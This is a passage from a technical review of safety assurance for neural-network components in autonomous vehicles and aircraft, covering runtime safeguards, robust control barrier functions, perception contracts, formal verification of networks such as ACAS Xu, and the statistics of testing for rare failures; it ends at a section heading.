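Here Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the monitor's range, and ε<sub>*t*</sub> is the chance that the monitor's calculation goes wrong at check *t*. The last term, η, is the remaining risk from the fallback controller and the vehicle model. If the calculation is exact and involves no random sampling, every ε<sub>*t*</sub> is zero. As with Simplex, the bound doesn't depend on the component that proposes the commands, so developers can replace that component even during a run.

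Γ must cover every check in the run. If engineers know only that each check has a 1% chance of missing the true state, they have to add these risks to bound the chance of at least one miss. At two checks a second, that bound reaches 100% after 50 seconds. Γ must also cover all the measured quantities together. Wan and colleagues point out that thirteen separate 95% ranges with independent errors are all correct only 51% of the time.

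The paper is a draft with proofs and no experiments. Besides some technical conditions, it assumes that:

- no command can bypass the gate, which is the only route to the motors and brakes;
- the monitor never relaxes its check because of something the learned component reports, such as high confidence;
- engineers have certified the fallback controller and know the remaining risk η;
- the bound on estimation error holds whatever the learned component does.

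The last assumption is the most demanding. An error bound calibrated while one planner drives may fail when a new planner takes the vehicle somewhere unfamiliar. The theorem also covers only failures of the component that chooses commands. If a neural network also estimates the state, engineers cannot replace that network without justifying Γ again.

### A limit on every monitor

The second theorem in the preprint concerns situations that look alike but call for different decisions. Imagine the rover in fog. The ground ahead may be solid, in which case driving on is safe, or there may be a drop. Three quantities describe the monitor's problem:

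- ᾱ is the risk, meaning the largest acceptable probability that the monitor certifies an unsafe command when the drop is there.
- β is the probability that the monitor fails to certify driving on when the ground is solid. Its usefulness is 1 − β.
- δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two situations. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to the same event, such as "the image contains a dark line". It is 0 if the readings are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

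Wan and colleagues prove that ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

With a risk of 0.01 and a distinguishability δ of 0.1, β must be at least 0.89. When driving on is safe, the monitor can therefore certify it at most 11% of the time. This is because the monitor may certify it at most 1% of the time when the drop is there, and replacing the drop with solid ground can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 10 percentage points. To reach 90% usefulness at the same risk, the rover would need sensors with a δ of at least 0.89.

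More readings can help if random noise is the problem. In one standard model, the upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of readings, so a hundred readings raise it at most tenfold. But if the drop leaves no trace in any image, δ stays at zero however many images the rover takes. A better neural network doesn't help either, because the theorem covers every way of processing the images.

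A rover may still be able to operate safely in fog. Its engineers could survey the ground beforehand and rule out a drop. The rover could also stop, or creep forward at a speed that is safe whether or not there is a drop. But it cannot safely drive on at full speed and rely on cleverer processing to tell whether there is one.

### Barrier functions with a margin for error

If engineers do have a bound on the estimation error, they can build it into a control barrier function. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, work that DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme partly funded, change the usual condition on the command *u* to

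∇*h*(x̂) · [*f*(x̂) + *g*(x̂)*u*] + α(*h*(x̂)) ≥ ε(*L*₁ + *L*₂‖*u*‖).

The left side is the ordinary condition, with the estimate x̂ in place of the true state. On the right, ε is the largest possible error in the estimate. The constants *L*₁ and *L*₂ limit how fast the left side can change as the state changes, and *L*₂ covers the part that involves the command. Because the true state is within ε of the estimate, the left side is still non-negative at the true state, and the vehicle stays in the safe region.

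For the rover, *h* = 4*d* − *v*² changes by 4 for every metre of distance, so a possible position error of 1 metre requires a margin of 4. At 4 m/s, the limit on acceleration becomes *d*/2 − 4.5 instead of *d*/2 − 4, where *d* is now the estimated distance. Full braking starts at an estimated 5 metres instead of 4. If the speed estimate could be wrong too, the margin would also depend on how hard the rover brakes or accelerates.

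If the error is large enough, no command satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues therefore calculate how much error is tolerable at each state, and from that how many training examples developers need near it. In their model the error is at most *L*γ + σ/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the current state, and *L* and σ are constants of the learning method. Four times as many examples halve the second term, but there is no bound if there are no examples nearby.

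This is better than an average test score, because a gap in the data removes the guarantee instead of being averaged out. But in the model, each image depends only on the vehicle's state. An aircraft two metres left of the centreline has the same position in the morning and the afternoon, though the images can differ. Thousands of morning images would make *N* large and the error bound small, but the bound could still be wrong in the afternoon. Developers could add the time of day to the state, but only if they already suspected that it mattered.

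Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, using a model trained on 800 camera images to estimate its position and tilt. The Segway left the safe region with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside with the added margin. They had set the error bound ε to 0.2, but the largest error in the successful run was 0.201, so the theorem didn't strictly cover that run. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, later demonstrated a version of the method on a physical Segway with a stereo camera.

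A method that demands one command suitable for every position the robot might be in has another difficulty besides the size of the margin. If the robot may be slightly to the left or right of an obstacle's centre, steering left is best for some of its possible positions and steering right for others, so the robot may dither. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared several approaches on a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. The table gives results from 1,000 runs of each approach at the larger of two noise levels. The comparison did not include Dean's original version.

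| Method | Unsafe runs | Runs out of time | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Small fixed margin | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Large fixed margin | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Margin that adapts to the error | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| One command for all possible states | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for the vehicle's own motion only | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
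| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The last two methods are new. One accounts for every possible state when it predicts how the vehicle would move without a command, but calculates the command's effect only at the estimated state. This avoids the dithering but leaves a gap in the proof, which a further calculation can sometimes close for the particular command. The other method replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, so the safeguard now contains a learned component. It is faster but has no formal guarantee.

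Rober and colleagues also tried the learned margin on a four-legged robot that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. With an ordinary barrier function, the robot collided in three of ten trials. It had no collisions in ten trials with the learned margin. But they had measured the drift in earlier runs and chosen the sideways error themselves, so they could set the error bound to cover both. Their method assumes that engineers know such a bound, and they didn't test what happens when it is wrong.

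### Perception contracts

A network may be accurate in the middle of a lane and poor near its edge, so a single error bound that covers both can be needlessly loose in the middle. A *perception contract* sets a range of permitted outputs for each true state. For example, when an aircraft is 2 metres left of the centreline, the contract might require the network's estimate to lie between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applied the idea to automatic landing.

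*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) sets out two conditions for a contract. *Conformance* means that the network's real outputs always fall within the contract's ranges, in every environment the contract covers. *Correctness* means that the vehicle stays safe for every output within those ranges. Engineers can prove correctness from a model of the vehicle and its controller, without camera images. They generally check conformance only against data.

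In operation nobody knows the true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. Their safeguard finds all the states that could have produced the network's output and acts as if the vehicle were in the most dangerous one. They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe if the contract conforms, and if any command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. The second condition is reasonable for braking but doubtful for steering, because a sharp left turn that may save a car at the right-hand edge of its lane would be a mistake at the left-hand edge.

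Miao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that kept its lane and followed another vehicle, using one neural network to detect the vehicle and another to detect the lane. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 combinations of track, weather and controller. With the networks, it failed in the 45 combinations that had fog or rain. The safeguard prevented 33 of these failures, and in those cases it increased completion time by only 2.8% on average. They traced the other 12 failures to conformance.

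Those 12 failures show how much the safeguard depends on the source of its contract. Miao and colleagues used another neural network to produce the contract, training it on about 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. On new data, the contract's range included the true state 91.2% of the time. If every check had an 8.8% chance of missing it, the sum of risks in Wan and colleagues' bound would pass 100% at the twelfth check. Most misses probably do little harm, since the safeguard still rescued 33 cars. But this is experimental evidence, and the theorem doesn't apply when the contract fails to conform. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns the contract from data has the same problem.

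In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) also learn their ranges from data, and claim only that each range contains the true value "with high probability". A quadcopter that used the ranges landed safely on its pad, while one without them failed. The probability is reliable only to the extent that the data match the conditions during the landing.

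### Perception Simplex

A car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim, Sha and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that relies on this to detect obstacles without training data. The paper reviews four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the system failed to detect an object in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

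Bansal and colleagues' monitor uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. On a flat road, the points where neighbouring beams land form a nearly level line. The line tilts upwards when a beam hits an obstacle, and a conventional program marks an obstacle if the line's angle changes by more than a threshold, such as 10 degrees. Bansal and colleagues use the sensor's height and beam angles to prove how tall an obstacle must be for the program to detect it at a given distance.

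The result also gives a speed limit. Suppose the geometry guarantees that the lidar program detects every relevant obstacle at 40 metres, and the car can brake at 5 m/s². If we ignore delays, the car can stop in time as long as it stays below 20 m/s. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the program detects, the safeguard brakes.

This bound depends on physical conditions, not on the network's incomplete data, so a truck of an unfamiliar shape is as easy to detect as a familiar one of the same size. The beams must return from whatever they hit, which they may not do if a surface is very reflective, absorbent or transparent. The obstacle must also be wide enough, about 17 centimetres at 75 metres for one sensor, and at least one beam must hit the ground in front of it.

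Fog is a more serious problem. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A sensor that reaches 75 metres in clear air would reach 7.5 metres in haze, where the car in the example would have to stay below about 8.7 m/s. In dense fog it would reach 75 centimetres. The car therefore needs a reliable way to measure visibility, a problem Bansal and colleagues leave to other work. Engineers can at least measure visibility directly, but they may not know which images will cause a network to make errors.

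### Letting the monitor use the network

Perception Simplex doesn't account for lanes, so it may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) reduces these stops by letting the safeguard use the network's lane detection. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything beyond the adjacent lanes. The safeguard can also send the obstacles it finds back to the planner, so the planner can choose another route before the safeguard takes over.

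Using the network's output in this way breaks the usual separation between a safeguard and what it checks, so Bansal and colleagues restrict which outputs the safeguard may use. They diagram how the functions depend on one another and allow an output only if it is *independent* of the function being checked, meaning that neither depends on the other, directly or through other functions. The safeguard therefore may not use anything the obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could then cause errors in both. It also may not use outputs that depend on the detector, because these would create a loop that the analysis doesn't cover.

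Under these rules, they prove that an obstacle-detection fault alone still cannot cause a collision. The proof keeps the conditions of Perception Simplex and assumes that the sensors work, that lane detection is correct, and that obstacles are stationary or moving away.

They tested the system in a driving simulator in clear daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed commands recorded on an empty road. Each system drove ten times past an obstacle in its own lane and ten times past one in the next lane.

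| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No system collided with the obstacle in the next lane. When Synergistic Simplex completed the route, it took 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 seconds for the network alone. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, neither safeguard completed the route, because each run ended when the car stopped. The driving network in these tests couldn't accept instructions from the safeguard, so Bansal and colleagues tested that link separately with a different planner and simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs in those tests. They have not yet tested both links together in one system.

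The weak point is the definition of independence, which rules out one function depending on the other but allows both to depend on a third. In the experiment, a single neural network produced both the lane and obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar inputs. Glare or fog could plausibly corrupt both outputs at once, but the tests included neither condition.

Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger, like a car with faulty brakes, and that Perception Simplex gives no guarantee in that case either. This is true, but Perception Simplex might still stop for a truck that Synergistic Simplex wrongly places two lanes away. Their formulas reflect this difference. Suppose both detectors fail, each failure has a 50% chance of causing an accident if nothing intervenes, and a lane fault has a 50% chance of misleading the safeguard. The accident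 risk is 75% with the network alone, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex.

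## Machine-checked proofs about the neural network itself

The theorems about safeguards assume that the neural network could output anything. The alternative is to analyze the network itself and prove that it never gives a dangerous output for any input in a stated range. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. A program called a *verifier* can check infinitely many inputs at once, including inputs that are missing from the training data.

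### Bounding a tiny network

Imagine a toy network that decides how many degrees a taxiing aircraft should steer to the left. One input, *x*, measures how far the aircraft is to the right of the centreline. The other, *y*, measures how far its nose points to the right. Both range from −1 to 1. The network has two neurons, *a* and *b*:

*a* = ReLU(*x* + *y*)

*b* = ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1)

steering command = *a* − *b*

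ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose engineers want to prove that the command never exceeds 1.2 degrees. Testing a million pairs of inputs would not prove this, because infinitely many would remain untested.

The quickest method uses *interval bounds*. The sum *x* + *y* lies between −2 and 2, so *a* lies between 0 and 2, and *b* between 0 and 1. The command therefore lies between −1 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because its upper bound combines the largest *a* with the smallest *b*, and *a* reaches 2 only when *b* is 1.

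Modern verifiers track such connections by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If *s* = *x* + *y*, then *a* is at most 1 + *s*/2, and *b* is at least (*s* − 1)/2. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels *s* and lowers the upper limit on the command from 2 to 1.5, which is still not low enough.

The verifier can then split the problem into cases according to which neurons are on. Each neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. Within each case the network is a linear formula, so its maximum is easy to find.

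| Neuron *a* | Neuron *b* | When this happens | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | *s* ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ *s* ≤ 1 | *s*, so at most 1 |
| on | on | *s* ≥ 1 | *s* − (*s* − 1) = 1 |
| off | on | never | none |

The command never exceeds 1, which proves the claim.

Each neuron can be on or off, so each one doubles the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verifiers avoid checking most of them individually. A verifier doesn't need to split a neuron into two cases if the bounds show that it is always on or always off in the range of interest, and it can skip a whole group of cases if the bounds prove the claim for that group. But these shortcuts aren't guaranteed to be enough for a given network.

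A verifier can also split the input region into smaller pieces. If it cuts the toy network's square of inputs into 400 small squares, each 0.1 wide, simple interval bounds are tight enough to prove the 1.2-degree limit. An equally fine grid for a network with five inputs has 3.2 million boxes. For a small colour photograph, which has 3,072 inputs, checking such a grid is impossible in practice.

### The ACAS Xu networks

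Most verifiers have been tested on the same 45 neural networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* that the system originally looked up its advice in a table covering 120 million combinations of positions, speeds and other conditions. Even a thinned-out table took about 2 gigabytes, possibly too much for certified hardware on an unmanned aircraft. Neural networks can approximate the table in about 5 megabytes.

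Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its relative heading, and the speed of each aircraft. The network scores five advisories, which are to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or to do nothing. The system follows the advisory with the lowest score.

A network that approximates a table won't always match it. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a simulated encounter in which the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision. That difference helped, but others might not, and simulations can check only a finite number of encounters.

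Guy Katz and colleagues published a verifier called Reluplex in 2017 and tested it on these networks. They wrote ten properties, such as that the network should not raise an alert about a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 claims. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three tools settled all 186 claims within a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

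A counterexample is a specific input, so engineers can run the network on it and watch it fail. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out the regions where each advisory is safe for a simplified avoidance system. They then used Reluplex to search a network for advisories given outside those regions and found thousands of counterexamples.

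### Following the aircraft over time

Each of the ten properties concerns the network's advice at a single instant. A network could pass every such check and still cause a collision, for instance by alternating between advising left and right turns until it was too late for the aircraft to get away.

To rule this out, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues combined the networks with equations for the motion of both aircraft. Their verifiers start with a region of possible positions, for example 5,000 feet either way in one direction and 200 feet in the other. They calculate every advisory the network could give in that region, then every position the aircraft could reach in the next two seconds under each advisory. They repeat this for the rest of the encounter. The aircraft are safe if none of the calculated positions brings them within 500 feet of each other.

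The calculated regions must be at least as large as the true ones, or the proof is invalid. If they are much too large, the verifier can't prove safety even when the aircraft are safe. An earlier method verified only 75% of the area in seven of the ten scenarios because it described the regions too imprecisely. With a more precise description, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved all ten scenarios safe over their whole area.

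These proofs cover five of the 45 networks, the ones for aircraft at the same altitude. They assume that both aircraft keep a constant speed and that the network receives exact positions. The ten scenarios don't cover every possible encounter. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) shows how much the assumptions about motion matter. It proves similar networks safe for aircraft whose movements stay within stated limits, but finds that looser limits can lead to unsafe encounters.

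An intruder that tries to cause a collision is much harder to handle. Genin, Papusha and colleagues studied a simple game of this kind in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (slides for a 2022 conference). Two aircraft fly towards each other and can only climb or descend. The intruder tries to hit the other aircraft, which can accelerate slightly harder. The network has just two layers of 16 neurons.

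Genin and colleagues divided the possible situations into 23.2 million cells and identified about 185,000 *critical* ones, where the aircraft can still escape but only if it acts correctly at once. If the network acts correctly in every critical cell, it avoids every collision. They could prove correct action for only 21,400 critical cells, or about 12%. The verifier found counterexamples in over 90% of the rest, although some may be false alarms because the researchers rounded the safety limits conservatively.

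Only 9.9% of the randomly sampled scenarios entered a critical cell, so a network can make mistakes in most of the situations that matter and still do well in simulation.

### Boeing's avoidance network

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023), in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, analysed a Boeing network trained by reinforcement learning to avoid other aircraft. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, takes a set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs and searches for a case that meets them all. To prove that the aircraft always turns away, engineers use Marabou to look for a case where it doesn't. If none exists, the claim is true.

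Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, summarized two of the results. When an intruder is flying in the same direction and is dangerously close (less than 2,750 metres away), the aircraft always turns away, as its designers intended. But when an intruder is flying towards it at the minimum distance, the aircraft does not turn away.

The second result is arguably more valuable, because it shows developers where the training was incomplete. It doesn't show them how to correct the network, and they would have to run the verifier again each time they retrained it. When engineers demonstrated a Boeing avoidance network on a test aircraft, they paired it with a backup planner.

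### What the tools could handle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the best picture of how far verifiers have come. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists seven tools in the final results. The field grew to 13 in 2026. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track, or 94%. The table shows some of its results.

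| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing, with generated camera images | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifying small photographs (vision transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
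| Recognizing traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every claim about the network with 138 million parameters, but left 77 open for vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the easy claims had been removed from their benchmark. Another benchmark contains networks rewritten so that fewer neurons are always on or always off. The rewritten networks compute exactly the same functions as the originals but are harder to verify.

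The competing teams vote on which benchmarks go into the main track, and the largest network was the same as the year before, so the 94% doesn't measure the share of practical problems that verifiers can solve.

### Why images are harder

For ACAS Xu, engineers can state a claim about all intruders within a range of distances, because distance is one of the inputs. A camera image gives a network thousands of inputs, and no individual pixel means "runway" or "fog". Nobody can specify which combinations of pixel values are photographs of real runways. Engineers train a network because they have no formula for the correct answer to each photograph.

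Most proofs about images therefore start from a photograph whose correct label is already known. They show that the network's label stays the same when every pixel value is allowed to change slightly, often by up to 1/255 of its full range. This covers a vast number of images, but all of them look nearly identical to the original. Cofer's taxiing network, which was trained only on morning images, could pass this test on all of them and still fail at four in the afternoon, when shadows change the pixels by far more than 1/255.

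The MetaRoom benchmark is closer to physical conditions because it tests whether a network still recognizes an object when the camera moves. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. For movements this small, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 claims.

Guarantees are much harder to prove for larger changes. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. One of them classified 83.5% of its unaltered test photographs correctly, and the verifier could guarantee the correct label for 66.0% when pixels changed by up to 2/255. Training a network of the same design to withstand changes of up to 8/255 reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs to 57.2%, and the verifier could guarantee the correct label for 35.5% under changes of that size.

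Small pixel changes can reveal weaknesses that testing misses. The most accurate of the three traffic-sign networks recognized 96% of German signs in testing. But no tool proved any of the 45 claims about the networks, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

### Proofs with a model of the camera

One way around the problem is to attach an image generator to the front of the network and verify the two together. The taxiing benchmark in the table does this, using the generator and controller from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent all changes in the surroundings. Engineers can then write down the set of scenes, and they know the correct answer because they chose the aircraft's position.

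The problem is fairly easy with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and nine tools settled all 60 claims. The claims are that the network's steering stays close to a simpler linear formula. They don't cover whether the aircraft stays on the runway, although engineers could use the formula to analyse its path.

But the generator is a neural network that learned from photographs, so the proof depends on a second learned component. It can also be hard to tell which component is at fault. In a similar benchmark, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools proved eight of the 21 claims and refuted 12. A refuted claim may mean that the estimating network misjudged the distance or that the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place.

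Cofer suggests describing scenes in a scripting language and producing the images with ordinary graphics software, which would at least make the list of conditions explicit. He proposes this as a way to measure the completeness of training data, not as a method of proof. However engineers produce the images, they still need evidence that real photographs resemble them, which no verifier can supply.

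### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds the 1 away. Subtracting first gives 1. Two computers that add up the same neuron's inputs in a different order can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network.

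Rounding error hardly matters for the toy network, whose largest command is 0.2 degrees below the limit. But when an output is very close to the limit, a claim that is true of the exact function may be false of the program on the aircraft. The 2026 organizers therefore ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. They accepted output errors of up to 0.0001 without penalty, but did not count such borderline cases against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but does not settle the correct answer on other software. Engineers can leave a margin larger than the rounding error, or use a tool that accounts for rounding. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

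Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN gave one, and the worst tool gave 955, partly because of a last-minute fault in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

A false claim of proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs of 123. ACT may have been right, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The organizers hope eventually to require each tool to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it, which for an aircraft would be much better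 than trusting the verifier.

### Small networks with a few inputs

Cofer replies that aviation can use some neural networks before it solves all of these difficulties. He argues that a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum, could already meet the requirements for even the most critical functions if its developers also manage their data rigorously. They may be able to show that training introduced no unintended behaviour, by formal proof or sometimes by testing the inputs on an extremely fine grid. He excludes networks that take images as input. ACAS Xu is one of his examples, and the competition results support the mathematical part of his argument.

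However, Cofer points out that such functions don't need machine learning, because conventional alternatives exist and the network only saves memory or computing time. Machine learning helps most with perception, which is also the hardest function to verify.

Small networks could be more useful inside the safeguard. Developers who cannot find a control barrier function by hand can train a network to act as one, then use a verifier to check whether it is valid. One benchmark in the 2026 competition has 12 such networks, for vehicles and machines with two to six state variables. To prove a function valid, the verifier must show that every state the function labels safe obeys the rules and that the system never leaves the safe region. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six functions valid and six invalid.

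## What test data can establish about rare failures and unfamiliar inputs

Verifiers can't yet prove that a neural network will interpret every real camera image correctly, so its developers mostly have to test it and use the results to reason about failures they haven't seen.

A test score measures how often the network is right, but the vehicle's safety also depends on when the errors occur. Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and is right 99.9% of the time. It makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so it is wrong 36 times an hour. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s moves half a metre between decisions. If the errors are scattered through the hour, they may be harmless, because the next correct estimate corrects most of the effect of each one. But if all 36 errors come in a row where another runway crosses, the aircraft travels 18 metres on wrong estimates, even though the network's accuracy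 is still 99.9%.

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) uses separate measures for the network and the aircraft in DARPA's taxiing example. For the network, it estimates the distribution of errors in measuring the distance to the centreline. For the aircraft, it uses the probability that the aircraft stays within a required distance of the centreline.

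The failure rates that designers want for critical systems are also far lower than the error rates of even good networks. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, that is 360,000 inputs per mission, so the chance of failure per input must be below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. This calculation treats every wrong output as a failure, which is too strict for taxiing. But even if only one error in a million were dangerous, a network that is right 99.9% of the time would make dangerous errors about 360,000 times as often as this limit allows.

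### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A long run of successes would be surprising if *p* were large, so engineers look for the value of *p* that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

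*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 such runs, engineers can state with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than one run in a thousand. Making the same claim with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 runs without a failure. If the system fails once during the test, the engineers need roughly 4,700 runs to support the claim at 95%. If they retrain the network after that failure, they must start counting again because the earlier runs tested a different network.

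Designers of critical aircraft systems often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain this figure in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and none is to happen in the life of the fleet, each can occur at a rate of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

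Under the 3/*n* bound, engineers need 3 billion failure-free hours of testing to demonstrate a failure rate of at most one per billion hours. That would take about 340,000 years with one aircraft operating continuously, or 3,400 years with a hundred. Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for a system with a ten-hour mission and an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Even 10,000 copies tested in parallel would take about 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

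Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could reach the target in 1.3 years. But a flight control system typically receives ten or more inputs a second.

Extrapolating from faults already fixed can also require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with an experimental program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. The trend is also doubtful for neural networks because a fix can introduce new errors, as happened when Fremont and colleagues retrained Boeing's network.

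### How many miles a car would need

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the RAND report that is the source of Neema's 11-billion-mile figure, applied similar statistics to self-driving cars. It compared the cars with American drivers, whose 2013 rates per 100 million miles were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. The table gives the miles of testing needed to support three claims at 95% confidence.

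| Claim about the self-driving car | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate (if the test has no failures) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower than the human rate (if it is really 20% lower) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

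The figure of 275 million miles is 3 divided by the death rate per mile for human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The last row is much larger because the test must distinguish two similar rates. In 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer cars about 99. In a tenth of that distance, the expected numbers are 12 and 10, and chance could easily reverse their order. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the test would need 215 billion miles. The calculation allows a 20% chance that the test fails to detect a real improvement.

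Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot use test driving alone to show, before selling their cars, that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Robotaxi fleets have since driven much farther, but they did so by carrying passengers, and the evidence was supposed to come first. The table's figures for crashes and injuries are less discouraging, but a car with few minor crashes doesn't necessarily have few fatal ones.

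Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disagrees with this pessimism. He calculates that developers typically need only millions of miles to validate the goal of no fatal crashes with 95% confidence, except in Sweden, where fatal crashes are so rare that they need 1.9 billion. But a few million miles without a death cannot by themselves support the claim in the first row of the table. Five million would show only that the rate is below 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate. That may be enough to expose a fleet that is far more dangerous than human drivers, but not to show that a fleet is as safe as they are.

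### Adding what engineers already know

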